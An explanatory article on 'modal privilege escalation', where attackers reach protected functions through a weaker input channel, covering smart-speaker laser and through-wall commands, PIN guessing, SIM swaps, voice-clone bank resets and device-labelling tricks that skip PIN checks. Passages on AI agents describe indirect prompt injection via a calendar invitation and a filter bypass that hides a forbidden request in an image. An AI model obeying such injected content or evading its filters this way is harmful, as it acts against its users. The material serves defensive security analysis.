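# Modal privilege escalation: reaching protected functions through a less protected input channel

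## Channels, gates and the least protected route to an action

Modal privilege escalation is the use of one input channel to perform an action, or obtain an authorisation, that a system protects more strictly on another channel. It arises in systems that take requests in several forms. A home assistant may accept speech, typed text and taps on a phone screen. A bank may serve the same customer through an app and a telephone line. An AI agent (a language model that can operate tools such as email or a browser) may read its user's instructions alongside web pages, pictures and messages from strangers. Designers rarely check the requester equally strictly on every channel, so someone who cannot pass the check on one can look for another with a weaker check.

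"Modal privilege escalation" is not an established term. The nearest wording in recent AI research is "privilege escalation through modality shifting", from Bhattarai and Vu's *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026). Software security has older names, listed in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. *CWE-288* covers products that require a login but have an alternate path or channel without one, and *Unprotected Alternate Channel* covers products that protect the alternate channel less than the primary one. Neither entry is specific to AI, or to speech and images. The evidence is therefore scattered across experiments on voice assistants, reports of telephone fraud, vendors' notices about lock-screen bugs, and tests of AI agents and of safety refusals. An experiment can yield a success rate,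 while a vendor's notice usually establishes only that a fault existed.

### A lock with two ways in

Some front-door locks open in two ways. The owner can unlock a phone and tap a button in the lock's app, or say "unlock the front door" to a speaker in the kitchen. Consumer Reports described how Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, handles these locks. Voice unlocking is off by default, and the owner turns it on by re-entering the account password and choosing a PIN. Anyone who asks Alexa to unlock the door must then speak the PIN every time, and three wrong PINs disable the feature.

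A *channel* is a route by which input reaches a system, together with whoever is able to put input on it. The kitchen microphone, for example, takes input from the family, guests, the television, a person shouting through the letterbox and, as experimenters have shown, someone outside with a suitably modulated laser. A *modality* is the form of the input: speech, text, image, video or touch. One modality can arrive by several channels. For example, the owner's voice may reach the lock through the kitchen speaker or through a phone.

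*Authentication* means establishing who is making a request, and *authorisation* means deciding whether to allow that requester the action. A phone's fingerprint reader authenticates the owner. An example of authorisation is a rule that lets the owner open a door at any hour but the cleaner only on Tuesdays. A *gate* is any check that a request must pass before the system acts on it, such as a screen lock, a PIN or a rule that makes an AI model refuse certain requests.

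The *assurance level* of a channel is how strongly the channel and its checks establish that a request comes from the authorised person. A tap in the app shows that someone holds the owner's phone and has got past its screen lock, while a spoken PIN shows only that someone knows a few digits, which anyone nearby may have overheard. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, its rules for developers who let people unlock cars by voice, requires a PIN or a one-time password and refers developers to a set of "authentication confidence levels", which grade how strongly Alexa has established a user's identity.

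### Borrowed authority

Privilege escalation means gaining access or powers that a system's rules withhold. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a Unix or Linux user with few privileges may exploit a bug to reach another user's resources (horizontal escalation) or to take over root, the administrator's account (vertical escalation). On Android phones, an app can escalate its privileges without taking over an account. For example, an app that lacks permission to read the phone's location can get another app that has permission to fetch it.

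The helpful app in that story is a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, introduced the term by describing an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The compiler also let any user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

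Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to keep them apart. Filtering file names would not have worked, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users can then give the compiler only tokens they already hold. Hardy built and sold a system based on this principle, so he had a commercial interest in the remedy, but his diagnosis does not depend on it.

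In his account, the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Similarly, a kitchen speaker that plays music for anyone who asks is harmless until its owner links it to the door lock. It then becomes a potential confused deputy, although nothing in the speaker has changed.

Security researchers call the speaker's standing access to the lock *ambient authority*. A program with ambient authority needs only to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the program's identity. Nothing in the request shows on whose behalf the program is acting. "Unlock the front door" is the same request whether it comes from a resident or a burglar. Adding a PIN attaches some evidence to the request itself, which is a small step toward the capabilities Hardy proposed. But a capability is supposed to be unforgeable,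 and anyone within earshot can copy a PIN.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a still older principle for where to put the checks, *complete mediation*, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They identified consequences that designers of multi-channel systems still miss. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal use. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised suspicion of any shortcut that lets a system remember an earlier check instead of repeating it.

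The clause about identifying sources is the hardest to satisfy. A lock that verifies only that a command came from the linked speaker checks every access but does not identify the person talking. Complete mediation rules out paths with no check, but it does not by itself determine how strong each check should be relative to the others. A simple cost model is more useful for that.

### The cheapest path sets the price

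Let P(a) be the set of paths by which someone can bring about action a, and let c(p) be what path p costs an attacker in money, effort and risk. An attacker free to choose pays

C(a) = min { c(p) : p ∈ P(a) }.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a method for laying out the ways to attack a system as a branching diagram. The method adds up the costs of the steps an attacker must complete, and uses the lowest cost where the attacker has alternatives.

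The numbers in this door example are invented. On the app path, an attacker must steal the phone (150) and defeat its screen lock (600), for a total of 750. On the speaker path, the attacker must get a voice into the kitchen (20) and learn the PIN (60), for a total of 80. A third path, with a total of 200, goes through the lock maker's support line, where a persuasive caller can get the owner's password reset and then log in to the app on another phone.

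| Path (invented costs) | At the start | Screen lock made ten times harder | PIN made harder to learn instead (60 → 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 750 | 6,150 | 750 |
| Kitchen speaker | 80 | 80 | 520 |
| Support line | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cheapest path | 80 | 80 | 200 |

The better screen lock doesn't raise the cost of getting in, because a burglar would already choose a cheaper path than the phone. The better PIN adds 440 to the cost of the speaker path but only 120 to the cost of getting in, because the attacker switches to the support line. In general, adding d to the cost of the cheapest path raises C(a) by d or by the gap to the next cheapest path, whichever is smaller. Schneier gives a similar example, also with illustrative figures, in which the owner of a safe raises the cost of bribing the person who holds the combination from $20,000 to $80,000. The cost of opening the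 safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the holder for that amount instead.

The formula also implies that adding a channel can never raise C(a), because a minimum taken over more paths either stays the same or falls. For example, adding voice control to a secure lock at best leaves its security unchanged.

The claim that strengthening any path but the easiest changes nothing needs some qualification. Paths may share a step, and hardening that step makes all of them harder. Difficulty also depends on the attacker, as Schneier stressed. A house guest can reach the kitchen speaker with almost no effort. A thief who has just snatched the phone in the street already has it in hand, so the screen lock matters a good deal against that thief. C(a) therefore has a separate value for each kind of attacker, and a designer who protects only against the average attacker may not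 be protecting against any actual one.

The effort an attack takes is also hard to measure, though some cases are easy. Saltzer and Schroeder worked out that a four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which is plenty against a person typing guesses, but a machine that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second. They added that many mechanisms resist such calculation because attackers defeat them indirectly, by waiting for a hardware failure or finding an error in the implementation. Experiments on AI systems mostly report success rates instead of effort. If each attempt takes effort k and succeeds with probability q, and the attacker can keep trying, the expected effort is k/q. This formula doesn't apply when a lockout limits the number of attempts. Against a random four-digit PIN, three guesses succeed three times in 10,000. But a lockout only limits guessing,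 and an attacker who has overheard the PIN needs one try.

### Posting by text message

One well-documented case involved no AI. On Friday 30 August 2019, intruders posted offensive and racist messages from the Twitter account of Jack Dorsey, the company's chief executive, to some four million followers. The posts continued for about 15 minutes, according to BBC's *Twitter CEO and co-founder Jack Dorsey has account hacked*. The intruders had taken over his phone number by a SIM swap, in which a mobile operator moves a customer's number to a new SIM card, usually after someone tricks or bribes its support staff. Twitter still accepted posts by text message, so whoever held the number could post as Dorsey. *Twitter CEO's hacked account sends racist tweets before being secured* (Culliford, Reuters, 2019) reports the same explanation from Twitter, which blamed a security oversight by the mobile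 provider.

Twitter said that its own systems were not compromised. That may well be true, and it shows why a count of the paths to an action should include those that run through other companies. A longer password on the account would not have helped, because posting as Dorsey had become only as hard as getting past a phone operator's procedures, which Twitter did not control.

Twitter had developed around text messages, and the BBC reported that the company kept tweeting by text partly for people in developing countries with high data costs. *Twitter suspends SMS tweeting after CEO hacked* (TechCentral, 2019) reports that Twitter temporarily suspended the feature within a week of the hack. Removing the least protected channel stops attackers from using it, but legitimate users lose it too. Smart lock owners have faced the same tradeoff. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that Google Home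 does not currently support voice locking or unlocking, citing the switch to Google's Gemini model and a limitation related to the required PIN.

### Five ways around a gate

The Dorsey case combined two faults: the text channel accepted a phone number as sufficient proof of identity, and the mobile operator gave the number to the wrong person. Fixing one such fault often leaves the others in place, so it helps to separate them. Five routes to a protected function come up repeatedly.

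The simplest kind is *a path with no gate*, where the designer protects an action on one channel but forgets another channel that leads to it. For example, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can operate through chat services such as Discord, reserves some tools for its owner. According to GitLab's *Discord voice transcript owner-flag omission could expose owner-only tools in mixed-trust channels* (2026), the code that handled transcribed speech failed to pass along whether the speaker was the owner, and the agent treated the speaker as the owner when this information was missing. Another participant in the voice channel could therefore have reached the owner's tools. This default contradicted Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. For weaknesses of this kind, MITRE recommends routing all access through a single point that checks permissions every time.

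On the second route, *a weak channel issues credentials*. The attacker uses the weak channel to obtain a password, a reset code or a phone number, then passes the strong channel's gate as the owner and performs the protected action there. The lock maker's support line in the invented example worked this way. Inspecting the app's login page will not reveal the fault, because the login page works correctly. This is why it matters in practice that complete mediation includes recovery.

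A weak channel that changes settings gives the attacker a more lasting advantage. If the kitchen speaker accepts "turn off the PIN", the PIN protects very little. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there is any way that a man called O'Hara could access file X. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change the rules on who has access, whether he can change who may change those rules, and so on. Rapid7 reports that in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.28, operators with ordinary write permission could use the agent's chat-sending function to change voice settings that its developers had reserved for administrators.

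Another route is *content taken for a command*. For example, an assistant reads a stranger's calendar invitation containing the sentence "unlock the front door" and unlocks the door. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it was only supposed to read, as though its user had given them. The model is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, except that it is passed language rather than a file name. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) formally defines part of the problem. Each piece of content c has an instruction level at its origin, P(c), such as "tool" for text that a tool fetched. The software around the model then carries the content through a series of operations into later prompts. Escalation occurs when the final level exceeds P(c), as when text from a tool reappears as if the user had typed it. This counts as escalation even if it causes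 no harm. The definition doesn't cover the whole route, since a model may also obey a stranger's text that is still correctly labeled.

Finally, a system may *enforce a rule on one modality only*. Here the gate concerns what is requested, and the requester may be who they claim to be. Bhattarai and Vu describe an organisation that filters typed requests for dangerous material. A user uploads a picture containing the forbidden request and types a harmless sentence asking for help with it. The filter examines the sentence, the vision component reads the picture, and the model answers. The example illustrates an argument and does not measure how often current models behave this way.

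In writing about AI, "privilege escalation" can mean either of the last two routes, which *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes. One gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. The other steers an agent into using permissions it already has, such as access to email or files, and doesn't depend on overcoming a refusal. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still unlock a door because of an instruction in a calendar invitation, since its owner asks it to unlock that door every day.

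## Home voice assistants and spoken PINs

A voice assistant handles a command such as "unlock the front door" in several steps, most of which work the same way whoever is speaking. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes three components. The first turns sound at the microphone into an electrical signal. The second listens for the wake word, such as "Alexa" or "OK Google", and interprets the words that follow. The third carries out the command, often at once and without asking for anything more.

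Unlocking a door by voice usually involves a second company. The assistant sends a message over the internet to the lock maker's servers, which operate the lock. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect devices to Google Assistant, includes example messages that give the device's identifier and the operation to perform but have no field for who spoke. The unlock instruction that Amazon sends to lock makers defines no parameters at all, so it can't include a speaker's name or a PIN. The lock maker receives only a request from a household's linked account. Any check of the speaker therefore has to be done by the assistant, which can compare the voice with a stored sample or ask for something more, such as a PIN.

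### Why being heard was enough

Home speakers initially carried out most commands without verifying the user. They have no keyboard or fingerprint reader, and several people share them. Sugawara and colleagues found that voice recognition on smart speakers was off by default, so the speakers accepted commands from any voice. In effect, the designers treated everyone near the device as a legitimate user and relied on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep other people away.

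Accepting commands from any voice works well enough for a kitchen timer, because anyone in the kitchen has presumably come through the locked front door. The reasoning becomes circular once the speaker controls that lock. The speaker accepts any voice on the assumption that the locked door keeps strangers out, but any voice can then unlock the door.

Assistants can learn to tell household members apart, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Speaker recognition* picks the most likely speaker from a small group so that the assistant can choose the right playlist or calendar, and a mistake means the wrong music plays. *Speaker authentication* decides whether to let someone do something. It has to work even when someone is impersonating another person, because a mistake can let an intruder into the house. Amazon's *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*, a guide for developers of skills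 (add-ons that connect Alexa to other services), says that "Personalization isn't authentication."

The same guide describes a case in which a guest, Mary, asks John and Jane's speaker to book a ride. Alexa doesn't recognise her voice, but the skill books the ride through the ride-hailing account that John has linked to the speaker. Alexa also treats people with enrolled voices as generic users of the household's account when poor sound quality prevents it from recognising them. Amazon presents this as normal behaviour, and it is convenient for a household with guests. But it also makes the speaker a confused deputy, because it lets an unknown voice use the account holder's authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice would be to deny access by default.

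### Commands from outside the house

Sugawara and colleagues showed that a command can reach a speaker with no one near it. The small microphones in speakers and phones react to light as though it were sound, so a laser whose brightness follows the waveform of a recorded command produces much the same signal as speech. The team shared the findings with Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford and others before making them public on 4 November 2019. The results apply to the products and settings of that time.

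They tested 17 devices running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal assistant. Most were smart speakers, and the rest included phones, a tablet, a camera and a thermostat. Four commands asked for the time, set the volume to zero, ordered a laser pointer and opened a garage door. The team counted an attack as successful at a given power and distance only if the device understood all four commands three times in a row. (Portal never understood the word "laser", so the team used only the other three commands for it.)

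At 30 centimetres, the laser power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home speaker to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9 phone. At 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, the Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus still recognized the commands from 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor available to the team. At 60 milliwatts, most of the speakers responded from the far end of a 50-metre corridor, and the phones and tablet responded from distances of 5 to 20 metres.

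These tests measured whether a device recognised the words when the laser was well aimed at its microphone. Recognition could drop sharply with distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. In a more realistic trial, the team aimed a 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a windowsill 75 metres away, and the command got through a closed double-glazed window.

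A burglar may be able to use sound instead of a laser. In *BarrierBypass*, Walker, Zhang and colleagues (2023) played ordinary spoken commands to a second-generation Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini through an interior door, a double-glazed window and a section of interior wall. With the best-performing voice, both speakers accepted the wake word and the command every time through the window and the wall, and through the door at up to two metres. At four metres from the door, both accepted the command 80% of the time.

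This worked partly because the door cut sound by only roughly 20 decibels, so a command played at 85 decibels emerged at about 65, the level Walker and colleagues give for normal conversation. The success rates are coarse, since each rests on 10 attempts. The command was also a single word, "Disarm", so the tests don't establish how well a longer exchange involving a PIN would work. The method mostly suits an empty house because the commands are loud. A laser is silent but needs a clear view of the microphone.

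### What the devices did for a stranger's voice

A device could still refuse a command after receiving it. Sugawara and colleagues report that Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from voices they didn't recognise, and suggest that this was because the speakers couldn't determine which account to bill. Yet the speakers accepted security-critical commands, such as unlocking a door, from unknown voices, although a lock's PIN still applied if it had one. The assistants could therefore already detect an unfamiliar voice, but their designers didn't use this ability to protect locks.

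Phones and tablets were stricter. Each usually has one owner, and voice matching was on by default. However, Google's and Apple's software compared only the wake word with the owner's voice. Phones trained on a woman's voice accepted recordings in which she spoke the wake word and a man spoke the rest of the command. A recording of the owner saying only the wake word would therefore have authorised any command that followed. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check.

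The check on the wake word was also easy to pass. The team trained four phones and tablets on one woman's voice, then tried synthetic voices from a public text-to-speech service, which offered 18 English voices. They found a match for every device, and one synthetic voice fooled three of the four. The experiment can't give a general error rate because it enrolled only one voice. But for this voice, an attacker needed at most 18 tries, compared with up to 10,000 for a four-digit PIN, and didn't need a recording or clone of the owner's voice.

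Cars had similar gaps, although the attackers could not drive them away. The team linked a Tesla Model S to a voice assistant through "EV Car", a third-party integration. Spoken commands could then locate the car, lock and unlock its doors and trunk, and control its charging and climate system. None of this required a PIN or a nearby key, but starting the car still required the key. Ford's own integration required a PIN to unlock the doors or start the engine, but it allowed unlimited guesses. The team opened the doors and started the engine remotely, but the engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park". In both cars, a safeguard outside the voice channel prevented theft of the car, but not of belongings inside it.

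### Guessing a PIN

A PIN is the obvious extra check on a speaker without a screen, and its strength depends heavily on how many guesses the system allows. In 2019, Alexa allowed three wrong PIN attempts before requiring the user to go to the phone app. Google Assistant left PIN checking to each device maker. Sugawara and colleagues tested Google Assistant's connection to the August Smart Lock Pro, then the most-reviewed smart lock on Amazon. August allowed PINs of one to six digits, with no limit on wrong guesses and no delay between them.

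Each guess took about 13 seconds, since the speaker had to announce the mistake and ask again. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes therefore took up to 130,000 seconds, or about 36 hours, and an attacker would on average find the right one in half that time. The team wrote a program to speak the codes in a synthetic voice, and it unlocked the door in both the three-digit and the four-digit test. The same arithmetic for other lengths shows how much depends on the limit:

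| PIN length | Possible codes | Time to try them all at 13 seconds each | Chance of success with three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 30% |
| 2 digits | 100 | 22 minutes | 3% |
| 3 digits | 1,000 | 3.6 hours | 0.3% |
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 36 hours | 0.03% |
| 6 digits | 1,000,000 | 150 days | 0.0003% |

The last column assumes that owners choose their codes at random. Many won't, and Consumer Reports warned users of Alexa's unlocking feature against codes such as 1-1-1-1. Suppose 2% of owners (an invented figure) pick one of three obvious codes. An attacker who tries those three would get into 2% of houses, about 67 times the rate in the table.

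A speaker that asks aloud for a security code for 36 hours should attract attention, but on some devices the team could turn the volume down to zero by voice command. An attacker could therefore use the same channel to silence one of the owner's few warnings, leaving only the lights on the device.

Limiting guesses also lets anyone the speaker can hear use up the three tries, which stops the owner from unlocking the door by voice until they go back to the app. This is a nuisance, but it is much less serious than an open door.

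### Overhearing a PIN

A spoken PIN is also inherently open to eavesdropping, including from outside the house, as Sugawara and colleagues point out. If h is the probability that the attacker has overheard a random four-digit PIN, and the system allows three tries, the chance of getting in is

h + (1 − h) × 0.0003.

Even if h is only 1%, eavesdropping accounts for about 97% of the total, so moving to a six-digit PIN would make almost no difference.

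Using the PIN for more commands makes eavesdropping more likely, because the owner says it more often. Suppose someone overhears one utterance in a thousand, which is again an invented figure. The chance that someone has heard the code after n utterances is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For an owner who says it once a day, the chance is 31% after a year. If the same PIN also protects two other daily commands, the chance rises to 67%. Sugawara and colleagues call this effect ironic. They also note that some services used one PIN both to unlock a car and to start it, and that people often reuse PINs across services.

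There are reasons not to require a PIN for every command, but leaving it off a sensitive one can be worse. In 2019, August locks and Ring alarms required a PIN, while "open the garage door" often did not. If the garage leads into the house, someone could use that command to get inside without the front door's PIN.

### Google's rules

Google now has two kinds of challenge for spoken commands. With "ackNeeded", the assistant asks the user to confirm with a yes or no. This can catch a misheard command, but an intruder can also say yes, and Google does not recommend it for security devices. With "pinNeeded", the assistant asks for a code.

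If device makers want Google to certify their product, they must use the PIN challenge for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, and opening a door, garage, gate or window. They must also use it for rebooting a router or changing its network settings. For locking a door, Google calls only for the yes-or-no challenge.

The PIN exchange takes two rounds. Google Assistant first sends the unlock request to the device maker's server, which replies that it needs a PIN. The assistant asks the user for the code and sends the request again with the code included. The maker's server then checks the code. After too many wrong codes, the maker can return an error, and the assistant tells the user to go to the maker's app.

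That "can" matters because Google's guide doesn't set a maximum number of tries or a minimum PIN length, the two things August got wrong in 2019. A careful maker can set a strict limit and use evidence that Google doesn't have. For example, under the guide, a maker may ask for a PIN to open a door only when the owner's electronic key fob is not nearby. But a maker who copied August's 2019 design could still follow the exchange as Google describes it.

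### Amazon's rules for house locks and alarms

At first, Alexa users could unlock an August lock only through August's own skill, which asked for a PIN (Amazon, *August Home Uses Smart Home Skill API*). Built-in unlocking followed in 2018 (Security Sales & Integration, *Alexa Voice Unlocking Skill Comes to Schlage Smart Locks*). Unlocking is still off until someone enables it in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's current documentation for lock makers, last modified on 30 September 2026.

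*What you need to know to use Amazon Alexa*, a customer guide from the lock maker Schlage, adds that the PIN has four digits and that after three wrong tries the owner is locked out and has to log in to the app and set up voice unlocking again. Amazon's unlock instruction doesn't include a PIN, so Alexa must be checking the code before it contacts the lock maker.

With this arrangement, a lock maker can't forget to limit the guesses. It also fits MITRE's advice to route access through a single point that checks permissions, at least for requests that come through Alexa. But the lock maker has to trust any unlock instruction from Amazon, because it can't check the PIN itself.

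Schlage also says customers can include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a stored set of actions that a single phrase can start. It doesn't say whether Alexa asks for the PIN when a routine unlocks the door. If Alexa doesn't, someone could use the routine to unlock the door by voice without the PIN that a direct request requires, so this is worth testing.

When a user disarms a burglar alarm through Alexa, either Amazon or the alarm company checks the spoken code. If the user has created a new voice code, Amazon stores it, checks it, and tells the alarm company to disarm the system only if the code is correct. If the user has kept an existing alarm PIN, Alexa collects the spoken code and the alarm company's servers must check it. The two exchanges may sound identical to the user, but the security of the second depends on the alarm company's software.

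### Amazon's rules for cars

For cars, Amazon combines a PIN with voice recognition. In Amazon's *Connected Vehicle Skills for Alexa*, when a user asks Alexa to unlock the car, Alexa identifies the voice and asks for that person's profile PIN, and the car unlocks if the PIN is right. A user can also set up a one-time password, which requires a registered mobile number.

Amazon expresses the result as a numbered authentication confidence level. *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* defines level 400 as a match on both voice and profile PIN. Any lower level means that Alexa identified the person by voice alone. The only level a skill can request is 400, but Alexa reports the level it reached, which may be lower. Alexa can also report that the user has failed too many times and that it has locked the PIN method.

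Amazon requires level 400 for unlocking or disarming a car remotely, unless the carmaker uses its own PIN. A carmaker's PIN must have at least four digits, and the carmaker must remind owners to reset it every 60 days. After three wrong tries in a row, the owner has to reset the PIN, and Amazon's test procedure checks that the old PIN no longer works. This limit would have stopped the unlimited guessing that Sugawara and colleagues found with Ford's Google Assistant integration. The 60-day reset limits how long an overheard PIN keeps working, provided that the owner acts on the reminder.

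A carmaker's PIN still has weak points. Amazon's *Alexa.AuthorizationController Interface 1.0*, the technical reference for this option, leaves it to the carmaker to check the PIN. It also lets users include the PIN in the command, as in "Alexa, start my car with PIN 1234," which saves time but gives an attacker who overhears that one sentence everything they need. Amazon also lets carmakers offer an opt-out after an owner has set a PIN, which is hard to reconcile with its rule that either the PIN or level 400 must protect remote unlocking.

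The main differences come down to who checks the code and who counts the mistakes:

| Spoken request | Who checks the PIN | What happens after wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant: unlock a door, open a garage or disarm an alarm | Device maker | The maker can set a limit |
| Alexa: unlock a house door | Alexa | Unlocking turns off after three |
| Alexa: unlock a car with a profile PIN | Alexa, along with the voice | Alexa can lock the PIN method |
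| Alexa: unlock a car with the carmaker's PIN | Carmaker | The owner must reset the PIN after three |

### Apple

There is much less evidence about Apple. Sugawara and colleagues found that Siri on phones and tablets required the user to unlock the device before it would unlock a front door or disable a home alarm, so the check relied on the screen lock rather than the voice. They did not test the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, and suggested only that its thick fabric cover might block a laser. The cover wouldn't stop a voice through a door. The 2019 phone result also doesn't establish how a HomePod handles locks today, whether it sends the user to an iPhone for sensitive requests, or which requests count as sensitive.

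### What the rules fixed and what they left to device makers

The clearest improvement since 2019 is in how voice assistants protect garage doors. Google's list of actions that require a PIN now includes opening one. For Alexa, Meross, a company that makes garage door openers, tells customers to set a PIN in the Alexa app before they use voice commands, in its help page *How to use Alexa voice command to control the smart garage door*.

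However, these rules depend on how someone has labelled the device. Meross registers its opener with Alexa as a "garage" in the US, UK and Europe and as a "lock" in other regions. In *Official Alexa Smart Home Skill for openHAB 2*, a forum thread about home-automation software that people configure themselves, one participant explains that the category "GARAGE_DOOR" triggers Alexa's PIN requirement. The participant suggests "DOOR" for anyone who would rather not have the requirement, though the motor and the door would be the same under either label.

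Owners have a reason to look for such gaps, because saying a PIN from the driver's seat is slow. In *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, a thread on the forum of another home-automation project, Home Assistant, a user complains that Alexa insists on a PIN. Google Home opens the same garage without one, so the user uses it in the car. Google's rule for certified products would require a PIN here. One possible explanation is that a home-built connection hasn't gone through certification, though the thread doesn't confirm this. One person's report doesn't show how common the gap is, but it does show an owner choosing the less protected channel to avoid the nuisance of a PIN. Anyone else whose voice Google Home picks up can then open the garage without a PIN too.

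Amazon and Google have also made it harder to repeat the Tesla case. Amazon doesn't currently let independent developers create Alexa skills for connected vehicles, which rules out that kind of unofficial integration. Google requires the PIN challenge to unlock any type of device.

Voice recognition has changed less than the rules for PINs. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* still describes it as a way to restrict purchases to recognised household members. Voice recognition is now also one of the checks for unlocking cars, but for front doors Schlage describes only a PIN. A visitor who has overheard the PIN could therefore unlock the door in their own voice.

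Even for cars, the two checks at level 400 are not fully independent. Both use the same microphone, so a good recording of the owner unlocking the car captures the voice and the PIN together. Voice recognition does help against someone who has overheard the PIN but can't imitate the owner. Amazon's definition of level 400 doesn't specify whether the voice match covers the whole exchange or only the wake word, as it did on the 2019 phones, or how well the match resists a replayed or synthetic voice. A one-time password protects better against recording, since the code has expired by the time anyone plays it back, and it also uses a second device, the owner's phone.

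## Voiceprints and telephone credential resets

A bank's telephone line can be useful to a thief even if callers can't move money through it, because it may issue new passwords or register new phones to receive login codes. The thief can then use these to log in through a better-protected channel, whereas a command to a smart speaker triggers the protected function directly.

### One call, two factors

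Suppose a bank's customers log in with a password and a code from an app on their phone. A thief rings the helpline and gives a customer's name and account number. The helpline checks the caller's identity, either by comparing the voice with a stored sample or by asking for personal details such as a date of birth. The thief claims to have lost the phone and forgotten the password, so the helpline removes the old phone from the account, registers a new one and issues a temporary password. The bank's website now accepts the temporary password and a code from the new phone, and the thief logs in and transfers money.

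The risk depends largely on how much a caller can replace in a single call. If the helpline can reset the password but can't register a new phone, a thief still has to steal the customer's old one. If it can do both, a thief who passes the helpline's one check can replace both of the customer's factors.

### How a voiceprint works

To enrol, a customer repeats a set phrase or talks for a while. Software turns the recording into a list of numbers that summarises the sound of the voice, and the bank stores this list as the customer's *voiceprint*. On a later call, the software makes a new list from the caller's speech and scores how closely the two lists match. It accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold.

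The same person never sounds exactly the same twice, so the software makes two kinds of error. The *false rejection rate* is the share of genuine customers it turns away, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of impostors it lets through:

FRR(t) = P(s < t | the customer is speaking)

FAR(t) = P(s ≥ t | someone else is speaking).

Raising the voice-match threshold t lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine customers. Those customers still need help, so the bank usually falls back on personal questions. A thief can then fail the voice check on purpose and answer the questions instead.

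The result of the second formula depends heavily on who "someone else" is. Testers commonly use *zero-effort impostors*, people who speak in their own voices without trying to sound like the customer. A speech generator trained on recordings of the customer produces scores much closer to the customer's own, so a rate measured on zero-effort impostors is a poor guide to how often clones will be accepted. If the bank raised t until the clones failed, it would also reject customers whose scores overlap with the clones' scores.

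Standards for other biometrics suggest how much more often a system could accept deliberate fakes than zero-effort impostors. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets accuracy rules for fingerprint and face checks. These checks may wrongly match at most one zero-effort impostor in 10,000, and should reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. Testing should show that they accept fewer than 7% of deliberate fakes, such as copied fingerprints. A system just inside both limits for false acceptance could accept fakes about 700 times as often as zero-effort impostors. NIST also allows ten failed tries before a delay if the system has fake detection. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Repeated tries with the same fake probably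 aren't independent, so the true figure may be much lower. The risk still helps explain why NIST accepts a biometric only in combination with a physical device.

### From the 2023 tests to the NIST ban

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Motherboard, used an AI clone of his own voice to pass the voice check on Lloyds Bank's telephone line. The next month Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia got into his own account at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, with a clone made from about four minutes of speech. Both men already had the account details the systems required, and neither was testing a credential reset. The two cases show that such an attack doesn't require a laboratory or a skilled mimic, but not how often it works.

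Attackers can easily find recordings of many potential victims. Brian Fending, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Deepfakes are killing biometric trust*, says that anyone who has appeared on a podcast or a recorded earnings call has provided enough audio for a usable copy of their voice. A customer can't replace a copied voice as they would a stolen password. But TechTarget adds that attackers often succeed by manipulating support staff and exploiting manual approval steps instead of attacking the biometric check.

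NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, July 2025) cover people who log in to government systems over a network. They state, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The rule makes no exception for a voice check backed by a clone detector. An agency can still take telephone calls, but it can't treat the sound of a caller's voice as proof of identity. The guidelines don't bind Lloyds, Centrelink or private banks in general.

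Companies continue to sell voice checks to call centres. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection evolving beyond onboarding into continuous financial trust*, from August 2026, describes a product from the voice security firm IngenID that compares the caller's voice throughout a call and looks for signs of synthetic speech. This could catch a thief who switches voices after the first check, but it would help less against one who uses a good clone from the start, unless the detector recognises the clone. The claims about the product's performance come from the seller.

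Banks are also buying more biometric technology. In a KPMG survey reported in Biometric Update's *AI fraud drives banks toward biometric identity defenses*, 32% of banking leaders said they already used AI-enabled biometrics for payments and access, and 72% planned to adopt the technology within three years. These figures combine faces, fingerprints and voices, so they don't show whether voiceprints are becoming more or less common.

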